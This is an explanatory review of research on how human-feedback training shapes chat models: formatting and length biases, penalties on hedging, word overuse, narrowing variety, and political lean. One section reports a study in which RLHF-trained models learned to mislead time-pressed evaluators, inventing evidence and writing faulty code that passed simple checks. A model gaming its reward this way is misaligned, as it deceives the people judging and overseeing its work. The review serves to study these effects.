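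In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used the data to find features to test instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how an answer's chance of winning changed with each difference when length was held constant, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. In Chatbot Arena votes, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of winning. The only stronger preference was against refusals, at 31 points. These are correlations, so part of the 19 points may be because models that write better answers also format them more.

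Chatbot Arena's own researchers had tried to remove the influence of style from the site's public ranking of models. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model a strength, s, that best explains its wins and losses. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added four measures of style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄)

Each d is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages, and each γ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. Winning votes through longer answers no longer raises a model's strength. Length had about eight times as large an effect as any kind of formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

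Differences in method may explain why the effect of formatting is small under style control, when Movva and colleagues found 19 points in votes from the same site. Their analysis treated all formatting as one feature, while style control divides the effect among three counts that tend to rise together. They also excluded mathematics and coding, where voters can judge answers on correctness. Style control cannot separate padding from content, so if a better model writes more because it has more to say, the adjustment removes credit that the model deserves.

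Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much a model can gain by appealing to voters' tastes. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but the score belonged to an unreleased "experimental chat version". The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which its answers were often long, chatty and full of emoji. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at about 32nd place. Meta did not explain in detail how it had tuned the experimental version, so the gap may reflect more than tone and formatting.

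### Confident wording

Style features tend to occur together, so training that targets one can change another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, the model's answers became shorter but overconfident.

Fein and colleagues don't expect a reward model's scores to be independent of confidence, since confidence, like length, can be a fair sign of quality. A good reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer.

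To test this, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer carried this hedge and the wrong one did not, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5 per cent of the time. Most of the models also scored a wrong answer lower if it was hedged, when they should have scored it higher.

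Reward models usually had a strong preference for directness even on questions they got wrong, which makes the preference more harmful. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version on 99.7 per cent of the general-knowledge questions it had ranked correctly and 98.6 per cent of those it had ranked incorrectly. AllenAI's model did better on one of the four sets of questions, where the two figures were 85 and 24 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers labelled correct answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the label each reward model preferred tracked its accuracy. The highest correlation was 0.35, and DeBERTa's was almost zero. Training on most of these rewards would do little to reward a chat model for expressing doubt, even when it was likely to be wrong.

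People's preferences about confidence are more varied. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. That feature combines honest doubt with evasion, so the result may overstate how much raters dislike hedging. On Reddit, giving a definitive answer raised the chance of winning by 8 points. But in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points. In Community Alignment, it made no significant difference whether an answer depended on the user's circumstances or gave a firm recommendation. A reward model that learns a general preference for certainty from factual questions could therefore score answers wrongly in conversations about values.

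A confident tone can also affect what raters believe to be true. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more or less assertive answers, then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported with those found in a more careful check. The crowdworkers missed more errors when the answers were assertive. Telling raters to put accuracy first may not solve this, because raters who do so will still choose the assertive answer if it seems more accurate.

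Technical language and vague claims can give a similar impression of expertise. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the plain statement that exercise keeps blood pressure healthy becomes a claim that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Vague claims are hard to prove wrong, so raters who look for mistakes may not mark them down. For both features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. In the training data, people only slightly preferred jargon, choosing an answer with it over one without it 54.4 per cent of the time.

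Across all five features tested, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Jargon and vagueness largely account for this gap, while the reward models and people agreed on lists. The averages exclude the LLM judges, which chose flattering answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. With only 100 human-rated pairs for each feature, the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences on jargon, vagueness and flattery are large.

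### Wrong answers that persuade

If raters mistake persuasive answers for correct ones, preference training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer or program was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the truth.

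After RLHF, people accepted more of the models' work, although the models had not become better at either task. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The trained models picked out or invented evidence to support wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but the reward was an imperfect measure of correctness, and they learned ways to raise it that also misled people in a hurry.

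This is stronger evidence about training than the studies of reward models, because the researchers compared models before and after RLHF and measured the effect on people. But the models were fairly small and the evaluators had little time, so the results do not show how often this happens in commercial systems. Experts with better tools might have caught more mistakes. However, paid raters also work under time pressure, and some of the answers they judge are hard to check.

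### Overused words

Chat models are known for overusing certain words, most famously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscore", that had become much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, the choice of algorithm or the training text caused the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with a role for RLHF, but an exploratory study with human participants gave less clear results, since people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

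*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, makes a stronger case. They compared versions of Meta's Llama model to find words that became more frequent after training on human feedback. They then imitated the rating process by showing people variants of the same text, and found that participants systematically preferred variants containing some of these words.

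The second study shows that raters can prefer particular words and that a tuned model overuses such words, but it doesn't show that the preference causes the overuse. Testing that would require training models on choices with and without this preference and counting the words in their output. As with sycophancy, the overuse may also have come from the example answers used for SFT.

### A taste for particular models' writing

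Reward models may also favour the general style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suspected this because language models write many of the answers in preference data. If one model's answers often win, a reward model might learn to recognise that model's style.

To measure style, the researchers took 4,800 answers from 24 language models and calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to each answer. If one of the ten assigned an answer a higher probability than the others did, the answer resembled that model's own writing. They then checked whether answers closer to a model's style earned higher rewards.

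The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1 per cent of the variation in how a reward model ranked the answers. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text in the style of Llama-2-7B, with a correlation of −0.21.

A reward model's preference for the language model it was built from cannot explain the whole pattern, because Skywork-Llama-8B was built from a Llama 3.1 model but slightly favoured the Qwen style over that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Quality might explain part of it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is newer and more capable than the Llama 2 models, so text that resembles its writing may be better. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with those of the others, which removes the effect of text to which every model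 assigns a high probability but does not control for the quality of the answers. A stricter test would have several models express the same content, as the rewriting experiments did for lists and jargon.

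## Loss of variety in what models write

In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a chat model answers five requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke. This doesn't matter to someone who wants one joke, but a person who wants several ideas gets only one, and other people who make the same request get that one too. Preference training can narrow a model's answers in at least three ways, and it has done so in some experiments. However, the open models that researchers have followed through training already gave similar answers after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference training began. Even base models repeat themselves when the prompt makes them continue a chat assistant's reply.

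### Measuring variety

Variety *within a prompt* is how much one model's answers to the same request differ. Variety *across prompts* is how much a model's answers change from one request to another. A model that starts both recipes and condolence messages with the same cheerful sentence has too little of it. Variety *across models* is how much different models' answers to the same request differ. If fifteen models each repeat a single joke, and each model's joke is different, the answers vary widely across models but not within a prompt.

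Researchers compare answers in three ways:

- *Lexical* measures count the words and phrases that answers share. They miss paraphrases.
- *Syntactic* measures compare structure. For computer programs, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, count how many changes would turn one program's grammatical tree into another's, ignoring comments and variable names.
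- *Semantic* measures compare meaning. Usually a model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. Alternatively, a language model labels the main idea of each answer.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared 100 prompts and found that those that led a model to reuse the same words also tended to produce answers with similar meanings (median correlations of 0.71 to 0.78). Repeated phrases were less strongly correlated with similar meanings.

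Skobelev and colleagues use the *collision probability*, C, which is the chance that two independent answers to a prompt match. If a model tells three jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. Dividing 1 by C gives the *effective number* of answers, here about 2.6. Three equally likely jokes would give 3, and a model that always told the same joke would give 1.

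Whether a model counts as narrow also depends on the comparison. Wu and colleagues coined the term *generative monoculture* for output much less varied than the training data available for the task (quoted in Peter, Simperl and Devlin, *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). Other researchers compare a model with its earlier checkpoints or with people. A model can be narrower than its base version and still more varied than human writers.

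### How a reward can narrow answers

Strong optimisation enlarges small differences in reward, so one of several almost equally good answers can displace the others. Suppose three jokes start out equally likely and have rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Raters would choose the best over the worst only 60 per cent of the time, but at β = 10 the trained model tells the best one 87 per cent of the time.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this kind of outcome "preference collapse" and proposes adding a term to the objective that rewards spread-out probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that the KL penalty alone does not preserve the starting model's variety.

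Using a single reward to represent raters who disagree can also narrow what a model writes. Suppose 40 per cent of raters like puns best and dry jokes least, and another 40 per cent have the opposite taste. Both groups rank a mild, inoffensive joke second. The remaining 20 per cent like the mild joke best and are evenly split between puns and dry jokes.

The mild joke then beats both the pun and the dry joke 60 to 40, and those two tie. A Bradley-Terry reward fits these votes perfectly by scoring the mild joke 0.41 higher than each of the others. If the model starts with equal probabilities, at β = 5 it tells the mild joke 79 per cent of the time, although 80 per cent of the raters prefer another joke. More votes would not change this. Skobelev and colleagues note that earlier work found that pooling raters in this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that favours options with broad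 support over those that some voters love and others dislike.

### A taste for familiar text

The third explanation is that raters prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias* and relate it to findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives an answer, because a base model has learned what text usually looks like. They write the reward as

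r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_base(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (The full formula also has a noise term, which is the same for all answers to a prompt and so makes no difference.) Putting this reward into the exact solution of the training objective gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + αβ) · e^(β · r_true(x, y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". *Verbalized Sampling* writes the exponent as 1 + α/β because its β is the weight on the KL penalty.

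If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. The table shows the effect on the three jokes with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Exponent, 1 + αβ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Effective number |
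|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 1.2 |

No rater in this example thinks the first joke is funnier. A slight preference for familiar wording breaks the tie, and optimisation then amplifies that preference. Because the bias is in the raters' choices, a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still pass it on.

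*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

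This is good evidence that familiar text gets higher ratings, but weaker evidence that raters are biased toward it. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to clear prose than to muddled prose, so part of α could reflect quality.

The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula, because it uses log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 for a 100-token answer, and an exponent of 5 would require a β of about 700. A much smaller exponent could still matter, since long answers can differ enormously in total probability. But we can't predict the amount of narrowing from this estimate alone, and the estimate comes from ratings rather than from models trained with and without the bias.

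### Similar answers from different models

The best-known evidence of narrow output comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, each with many possible good answers, and picked 100 for testing. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. Even with settings that allowed plenty of randomness, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers to unrelated requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2.

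Different models also resembled one another, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the two used several of the same phrases in product descriptions for a phone case. Two other models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers to each request from all 25 models and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight different models.

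A user who is tired of one assistant's ideas may therefore gain little by trying another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on text that other models wrote, but they did not test either explanation.

The similarity scores overstate the narrowing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. They argue that answers to unrelated requests are too low a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8.

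Some narrowing remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The count of eight models is harder to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if every model kept to its own style, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 models that are each reasonably original.

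Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's most striking example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. A language model labelled each comparison in the answers from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90 per cent of the answers, thieves in 4.5 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. One idea dominated and many others were rare, which is if anything more concentrated than two groups would be. In a newer set of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rivers appeared in 81 per cent. But of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time had the least variety within models.

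Neither study shows whether people would write with more variety. Human writers might also choose the river often, since it is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

### Scoring equally good answers

If several answers to a request are equally good, a reward model should give them about the same score. Otherwise training will teach the model to favour one of them because of accidental differences in score. Jiang and colleagues studied how well automatic scores match people's views of such answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and collected 25 judgments comparing the answers in each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed, as expected for mottos and metaphors.

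The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models and four LLM judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. All three measures correlated less well with the human ratings among answers of similar quality, and among those that people disagreed about most. They conclude that reward models overvalue some answers that people like no better than others.

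The drop in correlation doesn't establish this. When all the answers in a set have nearly the same human rating, chance differences between raters make up more of the variation, so even an excellent reward model would correlate less well with people. A more direct test would compare the spread of a reward model's scores among answers that people rate as equal with the spread across good and bad answers. A wide spread among equally rated answers would matter a good deal at a high β.

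### Comparing models before and after training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF. According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied in both wording and meaning. Summaries of the same text became more alike, as did summaries of different texts. RLHF made no meaningful difference to variety on a second task, following general instructions.

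Model families also differ in when they lose variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues in which some lost most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO.

Peter and colleagues studied which ideas disappear when models' output narrows. They asked base and finished models from eight open families 64 versions of a question about the best response to climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions in the answers into 48 topics. The finished models gave a narrower range of ideas. They mentioned renewable energy far more often than the base models did, and nuclear power, political change and alternative economic systems less often. On poverty and homelessness, the average distance between the ideas in the answers fell from 0.71 for the base models to 0.59 for the finished ones.

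The article's claim that renewable energy became almost 50 times "more likely" to appear is based on a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than the change in how often the topic appears. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20 per cent of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise this to 92 per cent, which is less than five times as often. The figure also comes from comparing large finished models with small base models, so size accounts for some of it.

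The finished models tended to write more concisely, which leaves less room for secondary topics. Peter and colleagues treat everything after pre-training as one step, so their results do not show how much of the narrowing came from preference training. The neglected topics also vary between models, since newer commercial models brought up nuclear power much more often than the small open ones did.

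### Favourites already present in base models

Fortier and colleagues looked for the training stage at which a model's answers become alike. They gave the 100 test requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at the end of SFT, DPO and RLVR. After SFT, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. Nearly the same requests had the most uniform answers after SFT and at the end of training.

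This suggests that preference training did little to narrow these models' answers, but it doesn't show that SFT had already made them unusually narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 even between answers with different ideas. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which can't answer such requests without special prompts.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, themselves. Their training set had 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The resulting model tended to repeat one comparison each for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, but its comparisons for hope were more varied. None of the repeated comparisons appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so they presumably came from pre-training.

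Next, the researchers added one metaphor per topic to the training set. When they added the comparison the model already produced most often, it appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of new answers. When they added the sixth most common one, it appeared in 1 to 12 per cent. When they added a food metaphor that the model had never produced, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up and usually kept producing its most common comparison.

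Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that SFT can amplify ideas a model already favours but not introduce new ones. That is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned the food metaphor for time after seeing five to seven copies. Commercial SFT datasets are far larger and may well repeat an idea that often. The experiment does show that a model takes up an idea much more easily if it already tends towards it.

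Finally, the researchers tested three base models directly. When Llama 3.1 8B only completed a sentence beginning "time is", it gave varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, 87 per cent of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85 per cent of OLMo 3's metaphors and 76 per cent of Qwen3's compared time to a thief. For hope and nostalgia, no single comparison made up more than 34 per cent of a model's metaphors.

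Base models therefore already contain the narrow answers, and writing like an assistant is enough to bring them out. Typicality bias can't be the whole cause, since these models had not yet been trained on raters' choices. It may still strengthen a model's preference for its favourite answers later, during that training. If that were its only effect, a finished model would have the same favourite as its base model, and in the Llama 3.1 family it sometimes did not. But a base model's favourite also depends on the prompt, so this difference is only weak evidence against the theory.

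As with sycophancy, base models may also have picked up some of this lack of variety from earlier chat models' text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that exposure to such text may explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to converge. They did not analyse the pre-training data in detail, but a preliminary check found that the frequency of a comparison in that data can't by itself predict which comparisons a model uses most. It is also not yet known whether models converge in other kinds of writing as they do in metaphors.

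### When fine-tuning restores variety

SFT does not always reduce the variety of a model's answers. Skobelev and colleagues compared the variety of models' and people's answers using the *collision ratio*, the model's collision probability divided by the human one. The model repeats itself more than people do if the ratio is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

In one experiment, four small chat models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three models started with only about one to two thirds of the human effective number of answers (median human-to-model ratios between 1.6 and 2.9). The researchers then fine-tuned each model on real people's responses. After about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 on all three surveys. A small amount of data could reduce variety, however, as it did for the fourth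 model, Qwen3.5-2B, which started near the human level. Its ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey early in training, then recovered.

In the other experiment with human data, the models wrote computer programs. Two Gemma models wrote less varied programs than humans did, while two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

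To explain why training on limited data can go either way, Skobelev and colleagues break down the error. Let p be the human probability of each answer, q the model's, and b the average of q − p over many training runs. Then

average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σb² + 2Σpb

The first two terms are never negative. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but training on a small sample gives 60–40 in half the runs and 40–60 in the rest. The model is right on average, yet in each run C is 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can be negative. If people split 90–10 and the model always gives 70–30, the second term adds 0.08 and the last subtracts 0.32, so the model is more varied than people are. The total error also has a limit:

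|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

As a model's probabilities approach those of the people it imitates, its variety has to approach theirs. If the divergence between them is 0.01, for example, their collision probabilities (the chance that two independent samples are the same) can differ by at most 0.1.

These results fit with the early narrowing in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, because SFT brings a model closer to whatever examples it gets. The survey data contained many people's answers to the same question, whereas chat models' SFT data often come from other chat models, whose answers may already be narrow. The experiments do not show what first made the small models narrow, since all four had already been through instruction training before the experiments. A model with a ratio of 1 matches people's variety but could still favour different opinions.

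### When less variety is better

On factual questions, training should concentrate a model's answers on the correct one. A model that endorses the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains in 30 per cent of its answers has more varied opinions than one that always corrects it, but that variety is not worth preserving. Different wordings of the correct answer may still be useful, for instance when a user did not understand the first explanation. Peter and colleagues make a similar point about toxic text, and warn that maximising variety for its own sake could bring back what training was meant to remove.

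Counting only good answers can reverse a comparison of how varied two models' writing is. If a base model writes fifty different stories but most are off topic, that variety is of little use. Fortier and colleagues cite a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models could outperform base and SFT models once the measure of variety took quality into account.

Developers usually train a model on factual and creative requests together, with the same β. A large β helps on factual questions, where the correct answer has a clearly higher r_true, because it rules out the other answers. But when many answers have about the same r_true, as with a request for a joke, a large β magnifies the raters' slight preference for familiar answers.

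## Positions on contested political and moral topics

On political questions, chat models tend to answer somewhat to the left of the American public, and their answers vary less than people's do. Where researchers have tracked models through training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often did more than preference training to set the models' positions. Raters' backgrounds affect which answers they choose, but ordinary preference data seldom ask them to choose between opposing political positions, which is one likely reason preference training had less effect.

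### Mirroring, leaning and narrowing

Suppose 100 people ask a chat model whether their city should introduce rent control, and half say they favour it while half say they oppose it. A model that *mirrors* its users argues for rent control with the supporters and against it with the opponents. A model with a *fixed lean* might argue for it in 80 of the conversations, regardless of the user's view. A model with a *narrowed range* brings up the same consideration almost every time, perhaps the effect on new construction, though people raise a dozen others.

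These effects are easy to confuse. Averaged over all 100 conversations, the mirroring model looks perfectly balanced, but it would have looked strongly left-wing if every user in the test had been a tenant activist. A narrowed model can also look like a leaning one. If 60 per cent of the public favours rent control and the model's answers always do, they match the majority's view but never express that of the other 40 per cent.

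Political sycophancy takes the form of mirroring, in which a model states opinions that match the user's. Perez and colleagues test for it by having users describe themselves before asking for the model's opinion. Raters reward mirroring to some extent. On contested factual claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 9.8 points in HH-RLHF, 7.8 in Chatbot Arena and 1.1 in Community Alignment. To measure a model's own political lean or a narrowed range of opinions, researchers need questions that reveal nothing about the user.

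All three effects could come from any of the following sources.

| Source | Mirroring | Fixed lean | Narrowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Texts usually keep to one viewpoint | Some views are more common online | A few arguments dominate |
| SFT examples | Answers go along with the user | Most answers take the same side | Answers follow one template |
| Raters | People choose answers that share their view | One group makes most of the choices | A single score favours the least divisive answer |
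| Written guidelines | Criteria reward support for the user | Criteria treat one side's view as harmful | Criteria prescribe the same treatment every time |

### Base and finished models in 2023

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it, both for the whole public and for 60 demographic groups. The score for a question is

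1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W, the Wasserstein distance, is how many steps along the scale one set of answers must move on average to match the other. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always picks the next option, the score is 0.67. If the model always picks the far end, the score is 0.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models. The table shows how closely davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a later model trained with RLHF, matched Americans of different political views.

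| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The finished model, text-davinci-003, matched every group's opinions less well than the base model did, but the fall was nearly twice as large for conservatives as for liberals. Much of the general fall probably occurred because the model's answers became less varied. On most questions it gave a single option more than 99 per cent of the probability, and it approved of Joe Biden with similar certainty. If liberals split 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores only 0.7 out of 1 for matching them. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common views and repeated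 the comparison, the model came close to liberals and moderates.

The comparison treats everything after pre-training as one step, so it does not show which part of training caused the change. The change was also not inevitable, because AI21's tuned model still behaved much like the base models.

OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups that resembled the raters described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. Almost none of those raters were over 65, and the models matched the opinions of people over 65 poorly. But the base models, which had not been trained on ratings, also matched older people poorly, and OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. The models' political lean also varied by topic. On religion, even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

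### Where training sets a model's positions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them along the way to find out when their positions changed. The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. The models answered each question five times in their own words, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

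Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' positions early, and the direction depended on the examples. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. These shifts matched the examples related to the test questions, of which 72 per cent were neutral in WildChat and 67 per cent were supportive in Alpaca.

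Neither Alpaca nor WildChat was meant to teach political views. Alpaca's examples were supportive across topics, so they may have taught a general habit of approval as much as a left-wing lean. As with sycophancy, raters may have had an indirect influence, because WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which had been through preference training.

The researchers then applied three kinds of preference training: PPO, DPO and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but makes no comparison with the starting model. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for some results but not all. Training on the UltraFeedback dataset reduced the share of neutral answers on abortion, immigration and climate change by 5 to 24 percentage points across the three methods. With SimPO, supportive answers on climate change rose by 27 points, more than Alpaca had added on immigration.

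Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally smaller effect to the data. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ more in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a language model write one answer supporting a given position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models with the supporting answers marked as preferred and others with the opposing answers.

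DPO raised one model's share of answers supporting immigration by 53 percentage points when supportive answers were preferred in training. Training it to prefer opposing answers shifted it only partway toward opposition, because it had rarely opposed immigration after SFT. SimPO raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points, and PPO changed almost nothing, though it had more effect with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Preference training can therefore change the political positions a model expresses if the preference pairs differ politically and the optimisation is strong enough.

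These models were small and trained on open data, and commercial developers may use more politically charged preference pairs. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues suggesting that SFT is also the main source of safety behaviour in Google's much larger Gemini.

### Whose country the opinions resemble

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared base and finished models with public opinion in seven countries, using 245 survey questions that people in all seven had answered. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2's answers resembled those of Americans than those of people in three other countries.

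| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 points | +4.5 points |
| China | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | +3.5 points |

The changes are small, but three other chat models showed a similar pattern. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to agreement with the United States, so the models seem to have moved towards Western opinion more than towards specifically American views.

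Human raters can't be the direct cause of the change in all four models, because only Llama 2 Chat was trained on people's preferences. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for the other three. Meta has not released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company can tell which training stage caused the change in that model.

### Truth and politics in reward models

A reward model can favour one political side even when its training data contain almost no politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair matched on topic and similar in style and length. Three public reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

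Ordinary preference data mix accuracy with taste, so the researchers also trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used three model sizes and four datasets, covering science questions, Wikipedia facts, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

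Factual accuracy is unlikely to explain why the truth-trained models lean left on labour unions, since whether unions should have more power is largely a matter of values. If the models leaned left because the left is correct more often on questions of fact, the lean should be strongest where the evidence is clearest. But it was about 0.23 points of reward on labour unions and only 0.07 on climate change, and on the death penalty the models favoured the right by 0.15. These figures add the overall effect in the researchers' regression to the effect for each topic.

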